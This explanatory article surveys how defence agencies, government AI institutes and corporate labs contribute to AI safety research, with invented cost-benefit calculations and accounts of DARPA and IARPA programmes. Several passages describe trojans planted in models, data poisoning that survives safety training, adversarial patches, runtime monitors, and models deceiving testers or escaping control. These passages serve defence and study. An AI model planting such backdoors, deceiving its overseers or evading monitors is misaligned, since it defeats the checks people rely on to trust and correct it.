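# Contribution of large government and corporate research labs to AI safety research

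## Which laboratories are meant, and what counts as a contribution?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Universities and nonprofit groups do a good deal of it, and so do some of the world's best-funded research organisations: American defence and intelligence agencies, institutes that governments have created to test AI models, and the laboratories of large technology companies. Disagreement about how much these organisations contribute dates from when the field consisted mostly of small nonprofits and some observers expected richer institutions to take over the work. Part of the disagreement is about facts. Another part, which is easier to clear up, arises because people use "laboratory", "safety" and "contribution" in different senses.

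### Four kinds of organisation

A research agency is a government body that mainly pays outside teams to do research. The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. It is now part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Outside researchers in companies, universities, nonprofits and government laboratories perform all of DARPA's research, according to its *Funding Opportunities*, a guide for applicants from about 2009. DARPA's programme managers set the direction of this work. They serve limited terms and have wide autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*.

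The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) works in much the same way for the American intelligence agencies. Its overview of its methods (IARPA, 2017) describes programmes of three to five years in which scientists in academia and industry work under contracts, grants or prize competitions, with independent testing of the results. According to IARPA's *About Us*, the agency has no operational role and hands its results to the intelligence services.

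Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and they do research with their own staff. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, announced ten papers for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on subjects ranging from safeguards against misuse to the loss of human control (*UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025).

Among companies, general corporate laboratories such as Microsoft Research and IBM Research study many areas of computing, including safety. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety researchers can examine systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and they work for companies that make money by selling those systems. The distinction between the two kinds of company is not always clear in practice. *Real-World Gaps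 in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares corporate papers with university ones and groups Microsoft with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so its findings about "corporate" research do not describe frontier developers alone.

### Paying for research and doing it

If a university team publishes a paper funded by a defence grant, counting by the authors' employers credits the university, while counting by funding source credits the defence agency. This choice can greatly change how much a laboratory or agency appears to contribute. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (Probasco and Toney, 2024) found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author at a US defence organisation or an affiliated research centre. It excluded papers that the department had only funded, because authors report their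 funding inconsistently and the database holds little information about it. Yet the department sends more than half of its basic research budget to academic institutions. The exclusion would leave out nearly all the research DARPA funds, because the agency relies on outside researchers.

It is just as misleading to credit the funder with everything. DARPA traces the internet and small GPS receivers to "our innovations", although outside teams did the research and other organisations turned it into products. A funder does deserve credit for choosing the problem, and more credit when few others were working on it. DARPA sometimes starts a programme because it sees a gap in technical understanding and wants a research community to form around it, according to Matt Turek, then deputy director of its information office, in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview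 at the Washington think tank CSIS.

Funders and companies also overlap, because government agencies fund some company research. *Spurring Science*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that US government agencies awarded about 76 percent of their grants to academic recipients and only about 9 percent to industry between 2017 and May 2023. Seven of the ten agencies that gave the largest share of their grants to industry belonged to the Department of Defense. In December 2015, Intelligence Community News reported an IARPA award to IBM for work on quantum computing. That project would be counted twice if it were included in both IARPA's total and IBM's.

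Joint papers raise the same difficulty even without a government funder. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, credits a company with leading a paper only if its researchers lead the author list. Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers by that rule, and 107 if every paper with at least one DeepMind author counts.

### The branches of AI safety research

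The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* strongly influenced the field's technical agenda. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists its five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit loopholes in their assigned goals, supervision of tasks too large for people to check in full, safe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, and reliable behaviour when conditions differ from those in training. Researchers have since sorted their work in many ways, but five branches cover most of what large laboratories do.

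Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than write one.

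Robustness means that a system behaves acceptably even on unusual or hostile inputs. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a vision system read the sign as a speed limit sign, but a robust system would still read "stop".

Assurance is evidence, sometimes mathematical proof, that a system will behave within stated limits. An engineer might prove that the software controlling a drug pump can never order more than a maximum dose, whatever readings it receives. The proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, not just the ones someone tested.

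Interpretability means studying a model's internal computations to work out what it represents and why it acts as it does. If a chatbot gives a false answer, researchers might look for signs that it internally represents the true one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this matters for safety because a system capable of deception might behave well whenever people are watching, so its behaviour alone would not show whether it is safe.

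Evaluation means measuring what a system can do and what it will do in practice. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot in a hundred ways how to make a dangerous chemical, then record how often it complies and whether its instructions would work.

### Broad and narrow definitions

AI safety research has no agreed boundary, and where it is drawn affects the standing of defence agencies more than that of any other organisation. One borderline case is DARPA's work on hostile inputs. Turek explained its purpose with the example of stopping an image-recognition system from mistaking a tank for a school bus when someone has stuck a misleading pattern on the tank.

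The project clearly counts under a broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from AI systems. They argue for it partly on practical grounds, because a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar view in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group of those papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, which has little to do with fears about superhuman machines. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used a "very broad definition" in *Still a drop in the bucket* and estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Prominent clusters in ETO's earlier count, *The state of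 global AI safety research*, included data poisoning, explainable machine learning and the detection of inputs unlike the training data.

Much of that list could come from a defence research agency's plans. An army needs vision systems that an enemy cannot fool and software that does not fail in unfamiliar terrain. Turek said the information office aims for AI "that we can bet our lives on", and its programmes have covered hostile inputs, explanations of model decisions, fake media and mathematical proofs about software. If all of this counts as AI safety research, defence agencies are large contributors.

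A narrow definition of safety excludes most of this work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) restrict safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put the robustness and explanation of narrow or already deployed models in a separate class, which would include the tank project. Of 69,290 papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found 2,182 on safety. Their labels closely matched those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from overlapping conferences, on which papers concerned ethics. Their safety class was narrower, because Roytburg and Miller had included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro are critics of the narrow definition, which they think leaves out racial harm, but they used it because it governs the safety policies of frontier developers.

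The organisations that people take to represent the field reflect a similar emphasis. The list in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and many small nonprofits, all of which publish papers under their own names. Such a list will tend to miss an agency that contributes only through other people's papers, even where the work meets the narrow definition.

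*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws another boundary, limiting safety to unintended harm in settings without an attacker. On that view, the sticker on the stop sign is a security problem. Adopting the definition would exclude much of the defence agencies' record, as well as much of what frontier developers do to stop criminals from misusing their chatbots.

The definition at the start of this section falls between the extremes. It includes misuse and narrow systems whose failure could do serious harm, so protecting a weapon's vision system counts, but slightly improving the accuracy of a photo-sorting program does not. Including narrow systems is useful because a technique that researchers develop on image classifiers may later work on general-purpose models, and a count limited to general-purpose models would miss the technique's origin. A statement such as "defence agencies do a large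 share of AI safety research" may still be true on the broad definition and false on the narrow one, so the definition should accompany it.

### Four measures of contribution

Inputs are what an organisation puts in: money, staff time and computing power. They are the easiest contributions to quote but also the easiest to inflate, because published budgets rarely cover safety research alone. DARPA received $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, but that pays for work in fields ranging from biology to aircraft. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* puts DARPA's planned spending on core AI research in fiscal 2025 at $314 million, which covers research to make AI more capable as well as research to make it safer. Turek estimates that about 70 percent of DARPA's programmes involved AI or autonomy in some way in 2024, but that share isn't a measure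 of safety research either.

Outputs include papers, software, datasets, test results and proofs. Most people count papers because they are easy to find, which favours organisations that publish in journals and at conferences. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted in 2024 that OpenAI, for example, did not show up as a major contributor in the earlier Georgetown count.

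Uptake is the use of a result by people outside the team that produced it. Citations are a rough sign of uptake, and ETO found that the average safety article had 28, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A company building a method into its products or a regulator adopting a test is better evidence.

An organisation's counterfactual contribution is the part that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it. This matters most to anyone deciding where the next grant should go, but nobody can observe it directly. Estimating it means asking whether other teams were close to the same result, whether the researchers could have found other funding, and what they would have worked on instead. Stated intentions help only a little. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a report to Congress on federal computing research,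 says that US government AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". If agencies keep to that aim, they fund work that companies would neglect, but the aim is not evidence that they succeed.

Organisations' accounts of their own history also need care. IARPA credits the quantum research it funded with more than 1,000 publications and the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics, and says it has played a leading role in that field since 2009. But the laureates, Serge Haroche and David Wineland, carried out many of their prizewinning experiments in the 1990s, so IARPA's money cannot have caused those experiments, though it may have helped the field a great deal afterwards.

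The four measures can diverge widely, as an invented project shows. A defence research agency spends $12 million over three years on a warning system for driverless lorries, which is meant to detect weather unlike anything in the lorry's training data and hand control to a human driver in time. A university team and a corporate laboratory do the work, and the company adds computing time worth $3 million. The inputs therefore total $15 million, and the agency supplied four fifths of that.

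The teams' outputs are nine papers, a large collection of video recorded in storms, and a free software tool. If papers are counted by their authors' employers, the agency is credited with none. Two years later, uptake rests on the tool alone, which one lorry manufacturer has installed across its fleet. Hardly anyone has downloaded the video, and the army that the agency serves has bought a different product.

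A group in another country, with no connection to the agency, published nearly the same method eight months after the first team. The agency's counterfactual contribution through the tool is therefore about eight months of earlier use, including any accidents the manufacturer avoided in that time. Nobody else would have recorded the storms, so the video exists only because of the project, but it has done no good so far. If the university team would otherwise have spent those three years on another safety problem, the agency's total contribution is reduced by the value of that lost work.

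## Does having more money settle who contributes most?

AI safety research was a very small field when people first asked whether large institutions would take it over. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's review of the field, put the yearly budgets of two leading groups at about $1 million each. They were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Google or the US Department of Defense could have matched both with a tiny fraction of its research budget. Observers disagreed about whether such organisations would take up the problem in time.

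### A debate among small nonprofits

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. By mid-2010, GiveWell's followers had asked several times what it thought of donating to the institute, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). In February 2011, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked the institute's staff about its finances. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, according to notes by Karnofsky (2011). Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, earned about $80,000, and some visiting fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month. The staff had no immediate plans for more money. They thought a project to build safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the theoretical groundwork and the right team.

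Three months later Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had donated to it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. According to the edited record (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Amodei wondered whether insights from Google or Facebook would soon make the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps in Google's case, and expected more from neuroscientists and start-ups. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, so he preferred building tools that might prove useless to doing nothing. Karnofsky compared the situation to a bomb that nobody present understands, with a bomb squad that may or may not be on its way. He argued that people who know that little may have nothing useful to offer the squad and should work on something else.

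The fullest exchange took place in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student, met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and probably would not start. Karnofsky replied that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky's team and had to become an academic field like string theory. He also thought that powerful people would readily support caution about any technology with military implications. As precedents, Amodei cited NASA, which took asteroid strikes seriously, and DARPA, which he believed had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky answered that some dangers are much easier to explain to officials than others. He thought officials could understand the danger of engineered viruses but not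 that of AI. In a summary that all five participants approved, MIRI (2014) wrote that Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in January 2014 in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky thought that growing wealth had given more people and institutions the freedom to notice unusual dangers. Yudkowsky agreed that one should expect this in principle, but saw little evidence of it. He said that President Roosevelt had acted on a letter from Albert Einstein about nuclear chain reactions, whereas a modern president would not even read one.

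Other writers made predictions about who would build advanced AI. In *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), Hallquist asked why a small group should expect to beat Google or the Defense Department to human-level AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argued that the militaries of powerful countries were unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. Both predictions could come true without any of these organisations doing much to make AI safe. In a comment on Hallquist's essay, Muehlhauser called better-funded organisations "lackadaisical" about safety and expected at least a few of them to change, though not quickly.

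GiveWell, which advises donors, warned in 2015 that early efforts might prove redundant if other people did the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand.

### The argument from resources

Muehlhauser's *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) sets out an early version of the argument without endorsing it, and credits its structure to Carl Shulman. On this argument, AI will probably give visible signals before it becomes dangerous, because progress in areas such as vision and speech has mostly been smooth. Leaders who see the signals will take safety measures, as they did with asteroids, partly to protect themselves, and those measures will be enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that no visible signals would come, noted that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and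 expected the measures to fall short.

That reasoning concerns whether the world's leaders will cope. A conclusion about who contributes most to research needs four more specific premises:

1. Large organisations can do AI safety research.
2. They have reason to do it.
3. They will choose problems that matter for safety.
4. They will share the results with the people who need them.

All four assumptions are partly true of most large laboratories. The argument holds only if they are true enough that the laboratories with more money also contribute more.

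### Can large organisations do the work?

Hallquist drew his evidence for large organisations from history. The Manhattan Project involved more than 100,000 people, scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes, and the single-author scientific paper has almost disappeared. He suspected that people credit lone geniuses with the work of large teams, perhaps because major achievements in prehistoric bands often did belong to one person. Yudkowsky, whom he was answering, thought that scientific progress depends far more on time than on the number of scientists. He thought AI needed a few excellent researchers free to pursue a problem for years, while government funders wanted a progress report within two years. But he granted that governments got results when they paid for long-term research.

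Small groups also had advantages that money does not buy. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) argued that an independent institute could pursue research that academics found weird and could recruit in unusual ways. One of the institute's recruiting successes was a Harry Potter story that drew in mathematicians and computer scientists.

Hallquist's examples are most convincing where somebody has already worked out what to build. He acknowledged that the bomb project followed decades of basic physics. In 2013 the participants in the discussion disagreed about what a solution to AI safety would look like. Yudkowsky wanted a system with a transparent statement of its goals, built for safety from the start, while Steinhardt thought such logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. A big budget buys less at that stage than it does once the work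 consists of testing methods on real systems. The field has since moved a long way toward such testing. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people with almost any skills can now find useful, concrete safety work.

Much of that work is easier for whoever owns the systems. For example, to find out when during training a model starts to deceive its testers, researchers need copies of the model saved throughout training, access to its internal computations, and perhaps several new training runs that each change one thing. A nonprofit can try this on a small model, but the behaviour may appear only in large ones. A frontier developer has already paid for a large model to sell, so its safety team gets the most expensive thing it needs at almost no extra cost.

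In 2013, Karnofsky expected researchers to solve many of the hardest safety problems later, with help from more advanced AI tools. If he was right, the organisations with the best tools would have the advantage. Yudkowsky objected that there might be no time left to use such tools once they existed, and that nobody knew whether tools powerful enough to help would be safe.

### Do they have reason to?

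A company that finds a way to make AI safer usually gets only part of the benefit. For example, a method might cost $10 million to develop and bring the company $6 million in extra sales and avoided accidents, while saving rivals who copy it $15 million and sparing the public $40 million in harm. The total benefit would be $61 million, but the company would lose $4 million, so a company that cares only about profit wouldn't develop it. Economists make much the same argument for public funding of basic science.

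The gap between a company's incentive to prevent harm and the public's is widest for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does to others. A company may recover the cost of safety research by keeping the method secret and advertising a safer product, but its rivals' customers then go without the protection. The claim that large organisations have reason to do this research therefore conflicts with the claim that they will share it.

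Competition can weaken the motive further. Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* (2013), a collection of opinions, includes two arguments from the economist James Miller. In the first, about rival militaries, the United States and China might both prefer a slow, careful project on each side to a reckless race. But the United States would hurry either way, to win if China goes slowly or to avoid losing if China hurries. China has the same incentives, so both hurry. In the second, investors normally avoid a long shot because they could keep their money instead. If the project's failure would end the world, the money they kept would be worthless too, so the fear of losing it no longer restrains them. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but his short reply did not explain why.

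Paul Christiano, whose views appear in the same collection, expected economic incentives to help. He argued that when people cannot control an AI system well, the reward for improving control is comparable to the reward for making the system more capable. He also expected each new control problem to follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, which would give developers practice. The cryptographer Wei Dai feared that apparent progress on control would continue until some system crossed a threshold of intelligence and escaped control. He thought governments and companies might then rush to research better methods, but probably too late.

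Christiano's argument works best for failures that customers can see. A chatbot that ignores instructions loses sales, so its maker has a strong incentive to find out why. Few customers will pay extra to prevent failures that occur only in rare conditions, that occur only in future models, or that mainly hurt people who never bought the product. Commercial incentives should therefore produce a lot of research on frequent, visible failures and too little on other kinds, even at a company whose managers take those seriously.

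Public agencies avoid part of the problem because they do not have to recover their costs from customers. But a national agency still has limited reason to consider benefits to other countries, and Miller's race between militaries applies directly to defence agencies.

### Will they choose relevant problems and share the results?

Karnofsky thought academics chiefly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem for its importance rather than its fit with their training or career. Researchers at a defence agency or a company face similar pressures, because their employer's mission or products influence which problems they choose. They may still work on relevant problems for other reasons. For example, an army or a software company would want algorithms that detect when they are likely to be wrong, systems that keep working when their surroundings change, and decisions that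 people can understand. GiveWell's 2015 review listed all three among the research that Amodei and Steinhardt considered promising.

Any score for relevance also depends on the scorer's view of what could go wrong. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that aims to maximise the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with pictures of smiles. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of that kind implausible. They and Yudkowsky could have given the same research proposal very different scores even if they agreed about its quality.

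Nonprofits may withhold research just as companies and government agencies do, so their contribution through sharing depends on how much they actually let others use. In 2011, staff at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge of general use for building AI could be dangerous and work against their mission. Two years later, Muehlhauser was still unsure how much of the problem researchers could safely tackle in public. Their motive was safety rather than profit or military advantage, but outsiders still could not use any results they withheld.

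### An invented comparison

A simple calculation combines the premises by multiplying an organisation's yearly budget by the share spent on safety, the relevance of that work on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of the results that others can use, and the share that would not otherwise exist. This gives a rough dollar value for useful, additional safety research. All the figures in the table are invented.

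| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | A with more safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Share spent on safety | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Relevance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share others can use | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Share that would not otherwise exist | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Result | $0.6 million | about $2.8 million | $6 million |

Laboratory A has a hundred times B's budget, but the two spend nearly the same on safety, $10 million and $9 million. B contributes more because outsiders can use more of its work, and less of that work would have been available to them without B. If A raised its safety share to 10 percent, its contribution would grow tenfold and exceed B's. The two would contribute equally if A's share were about 4.7 percent.

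Laboratory A has less to gain from raising its other factors, because none of them can exceed 1. If it shared everything, its original result would rise to $1.5 million. If instead it shared no more than before, but none of its work would otherwise have existed, the result would be $2 million. Neither change alone would put A ahead of B. For a rich organisation that spends very little on safety, the share of the budget matters more than any other factor.

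Karnofsky complained in January 2014 that many people concluded a danger deserved their money because it was large, without checking whether anyone else was dealing with it. Yudkowsky agreed that this could not be right. He said that even the most important cause reaches a level of funding at which the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplication does not account for research that is impossible below a certain scale. If an experiment requires a $50 million training run, Laboratory B cannot get even part of the answer with its $9 million. Laboratory A cannot afford the run either while it spends $10 million a year on safety, but $100 million would pay for two. If A already has a suitable model from its commercial work, its safety team can do far more than its own budget would allow.

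Returns may also shrink as spending grows. Hallquist agreed with Yudkowsky that doubling the number of researchers rarely solves a problem twice as fast, but doubted that the effect was as severe as Yudkowsky thought. Suppose research output rises with the square root of spending. Laboratory A's $100 million then counts for 10 units and B's $9 million for 3. After applying the other factors, A scores 0.6 and B about 0.95, so B stays ahead even though A spends about eleven times as much on safety. The reversal in the table therefore depends on the assumption that output rises in proportion to spending.

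The factors can also affect one another. If A hires B's researchers, A's spending rises but the share of its work that would not otherwise exist falls, because some of those researchers would have done similar work at B. The sharing factor can mislead, because a safety method that A uses only in its own products scores zero for use by others, even though it may protect many people if A makes the riskiest systems. The calculation also cannot produce a negative number, so it cannot account for the harm Muehlhauser feared, that people could use research on safe AI to build dangerous AI sooner.

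Ideas are even harder to value in dollars. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. If a nonprofit spends little on an argument that later persuades a company to spend $100 million on safety, the calculation credits the company with the research and the nonprofit with almost nothing.

### What a small record proves

A rich organisation's small output also doesn't show that it has little to contribute. Yudkowsky came close to drawing that conclusion in 2013, when he said he observed that people were not making progress on safe AI and assumed this would continue. Karnofsky thought this was poor evidence. He argued that in many subjects, people said foolish things at first, when they engaged only casually, and the work became much better once the subject gained some credibility.

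A calculation with invented probabilities supports him. Suppose an observer in 2013 thought a certain company had a 50 percent chance of doing serious safety research within ten years. If the company was going to start later, it would have had, say, a 90 percent chance of having nothing to show in 2013. If it was never going to start, it would certainly have had nothing. The lack of research should therefore have lowered the observer's estimate only to about 47 percent. A failed attempt would have been much stronger evidence. If the company had already spent $100 million on safety and produced nothing useful, and such a failure was eight times as likely for a company that could not do the work, the estimate should have fallen from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

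Muehlhauser's guess that at least a few better-funded organisations would change proved right within three years, sooner than he expected. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three developments in 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, OpenAI's safety work gathered pace, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, made the subject a focus. Amodei and Steinhardt were among the paper's authors.

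This does not show that the richer organisations would have acted without the small ones. OpenAI did not exist at the time of the 2013 meeting, and new donors had entered the field in between. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research, about five times the combined yearly budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute, and researchers submitted more than 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. Many scientists were therefore ready to do the work before most large laboratories had begun to pay for it. Even with a correct forecast, a donor in 2011 could not have concluded that it was safe to wait. GiveWell thought that a mature research effort might need to be under way years before advanced AI arrived, and that building one could itself take a long time.

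## What have defence and intelligence agencies produced?

In 2015, DARPA began planning a programme on AI whose decisions people can understand, one of the subjects that Amodei and Steinhardt considered promising that year. Over the next decade, American defence and intelligence agencies funded several programmes on the reliability and security of AI, and four of them left a substantial public record. Three were DARPA's Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The fourth was IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). TrojAI's record is the most detailed because its final report of about 400 pages, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the programme's failures as well as its successes.

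### Explanations for people who rely on AI

By 2015 the most accurate AI systems were often the hardest to understand. A system might recommend that an intelligence analyst investigate some activity without showing why, so the analyst could not tell whether the recommendation was good. DARPA set up its Explainable AI programme to develop techniques that would help such users judge when to rely on a system. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 with teams from universities and companies, according to XAITK, the website of its public toolkit.

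Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme as it ended. Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. Some teams designed models simple enough for experts to read. Others trained complex models to produce an explanation along with each answer, or fitted a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one and explained the simple model instead.

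The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, of whom about 1,900 worked with a researcher's guidance and the rest alone. They found evidence that making a system easier to explain can also make it more accurate, perhaps because training it to justify its answers also teaches it more about the task. DARPA had assumed that this would require giving up some accuracy. The psychology team could not turn its theories into a computational model of explanation. The managers also dropped a plan to test every technique on the same few problems, so it is hard to say which technique worked best.

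Gunning and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the programme or for DARPA, believe that it stimulated research elsewhere. They say other researchers were already developing explanation techniques in 2015, so the agency probably enlarged the field rather than founding it. They also concluded that researchers still lack well-established ways to measure whether an explanation works. This matters for safety because an explanation can make users more confident without describing what caused the system's answer.

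### Guarantees for vehicles that learn

Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional control software will stay within safe limits. This is much harder for software that has learned from data, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Assured Autonomy used analysis tools to search, before a vehicle ran, for situations in which its learned software would fail. While the vehicle was running, a monitor checked for unfamiliar conditions and switched the vehicle to a safe response if it found any.

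Suppose engineers prove that an aircraft will never hit an obstacle on the runway as long as its camera can see 40 metres ahead. The proof does not cover fog that cuts visibility to 25 metres. A monitor that measures visibility can detect that the assumption no longer holds and stop the aircraft. Safety then depends on the monitor as well as the proof.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how teams tested their tools on three vehicles after 18 months of work. The University of California, Berkeley, and two companies worked with Boeing on a small aircraft that had to taxi along an airfield. The aircraft steered around an obstacle and, when the researchers obscured the camera feed, stopped until it could safely continue.

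HRL Laboratories researchers, working with an off-road Army vehicle, calculated which circumstances could make the learned software behave unsafely, then confirmed this in simulation. On the real vehicle, a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model behind the proofs. The third group, from Vanderbilt University, the University of Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman, sent an undersea vehicle without a map to inspect equipment on the seabed. It finished the job with much less time and energy than it would have needed with the usual step-by-step instructions.

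In its announcement, DARPA described successful demonstrations but gave no failure rates, so the tests show that the approach can work on real vehicles but not how often it would fail in service. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said important work remained before the technology would be ready for real use.

### Defences against deceptive inputs

GARD dealt with hostile inputs, which Turek illustrated with the tank and the school bus. An attacker can fool a model by adding noise to an image or sticking a printed patch on the object in view. Earlier defences tended to stop one attack and fail against others. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack, a theory of what makes models vulnerable, and more realistic tests. The tests mattered as much as the defences, because a defence can look strong simply because its designers tested it with poor attacks.

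The teams came from Google Research, IBM, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago. *GARD* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists four resources the teams made available to other researchers. Armory is a platform for running repeatable tests of defences. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers attack and defend their own models. APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object-detection systems in the real world. Google's self-study material contains "test dummies", each based on a common idea for a defence.

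DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that DARPA also gave some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the American military. Turek told CSIS that the programme had created some of its algorithms with researchers at Google, and that the office could adapt the tools to military needs. The handover is weaker evidence of uptake than use in a working system would be. The public release may matter more for AI safety, because any developer can use the tools without a military contract.

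The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and no new money for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA's AI Next campaign had invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018. Five years of GARD at $10 million a year would have cost $50 million, or 2.5 percent of $2 billion.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

A trojan is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian, and tests without the patch would not reveal this.

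IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The agency concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see how a supplier trained them. Cleaning the training data is also impractical when it comes from all over the internet, and even a small amount of poisoned data can compromise a model. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data allowed three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training.

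ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors, working with several universities. A separate test team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produced the models for these teams to examine. Over the whole programme, the test team made 19,264 models in 27 datasets and planted trojans in about half of the models.

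In the early rounds, the test team pasted pictures of traffic signs onto street scenes and added a coloured shape to some of them as the trigger. It gave these altered pictures a false label and trained a model on the whole collection. The team also put the same shape on other kinds of sign without changing their labels, so the model would misread only the intended kind. A detector therefore could not succeed just by finding a shape that made the model misread every kind of sign. Later triggers included colour filters over a whole image, phrases in a text, and the movements of vehicles near a simulated robot.

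The test team divided the models for most rounds into three sets. In the first round, it published 1,000 models with the correct answers so that contractors could develop their detectors, kept another 100 hidden for testing, and held 100 more in reserve. Contractors sent their detectors to NIST as software packages, and NIST ran them on machines without internet access and returned the scores. If contractors had received the test models, they could have examined them by hand, and the scores would no longer have measured the software. Because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and keep whatever raised their score, a detector might gradually become tuned to the test models. A much worse result on the reserve set would reveal this.

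Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a trojan. The main score was at first cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a clean model, the penalty is 0.69 if the detector gives a probability of 50 percent, 2.3 at 90 percent, and infinite at 100 percent. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers instead of improving detection, so the programme switched its main score to the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

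### Two ways to find a trojan

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights, and planting a trojan changes some of them. Weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the model. Suppose a trojan makes a model classify any sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign. The model must then classify a much wider range of images as speed limit signs than as anything else, which tends to raise the weights leading to that answer. A detector can add up the weights for each possible answer and flag the model if one total stands out.

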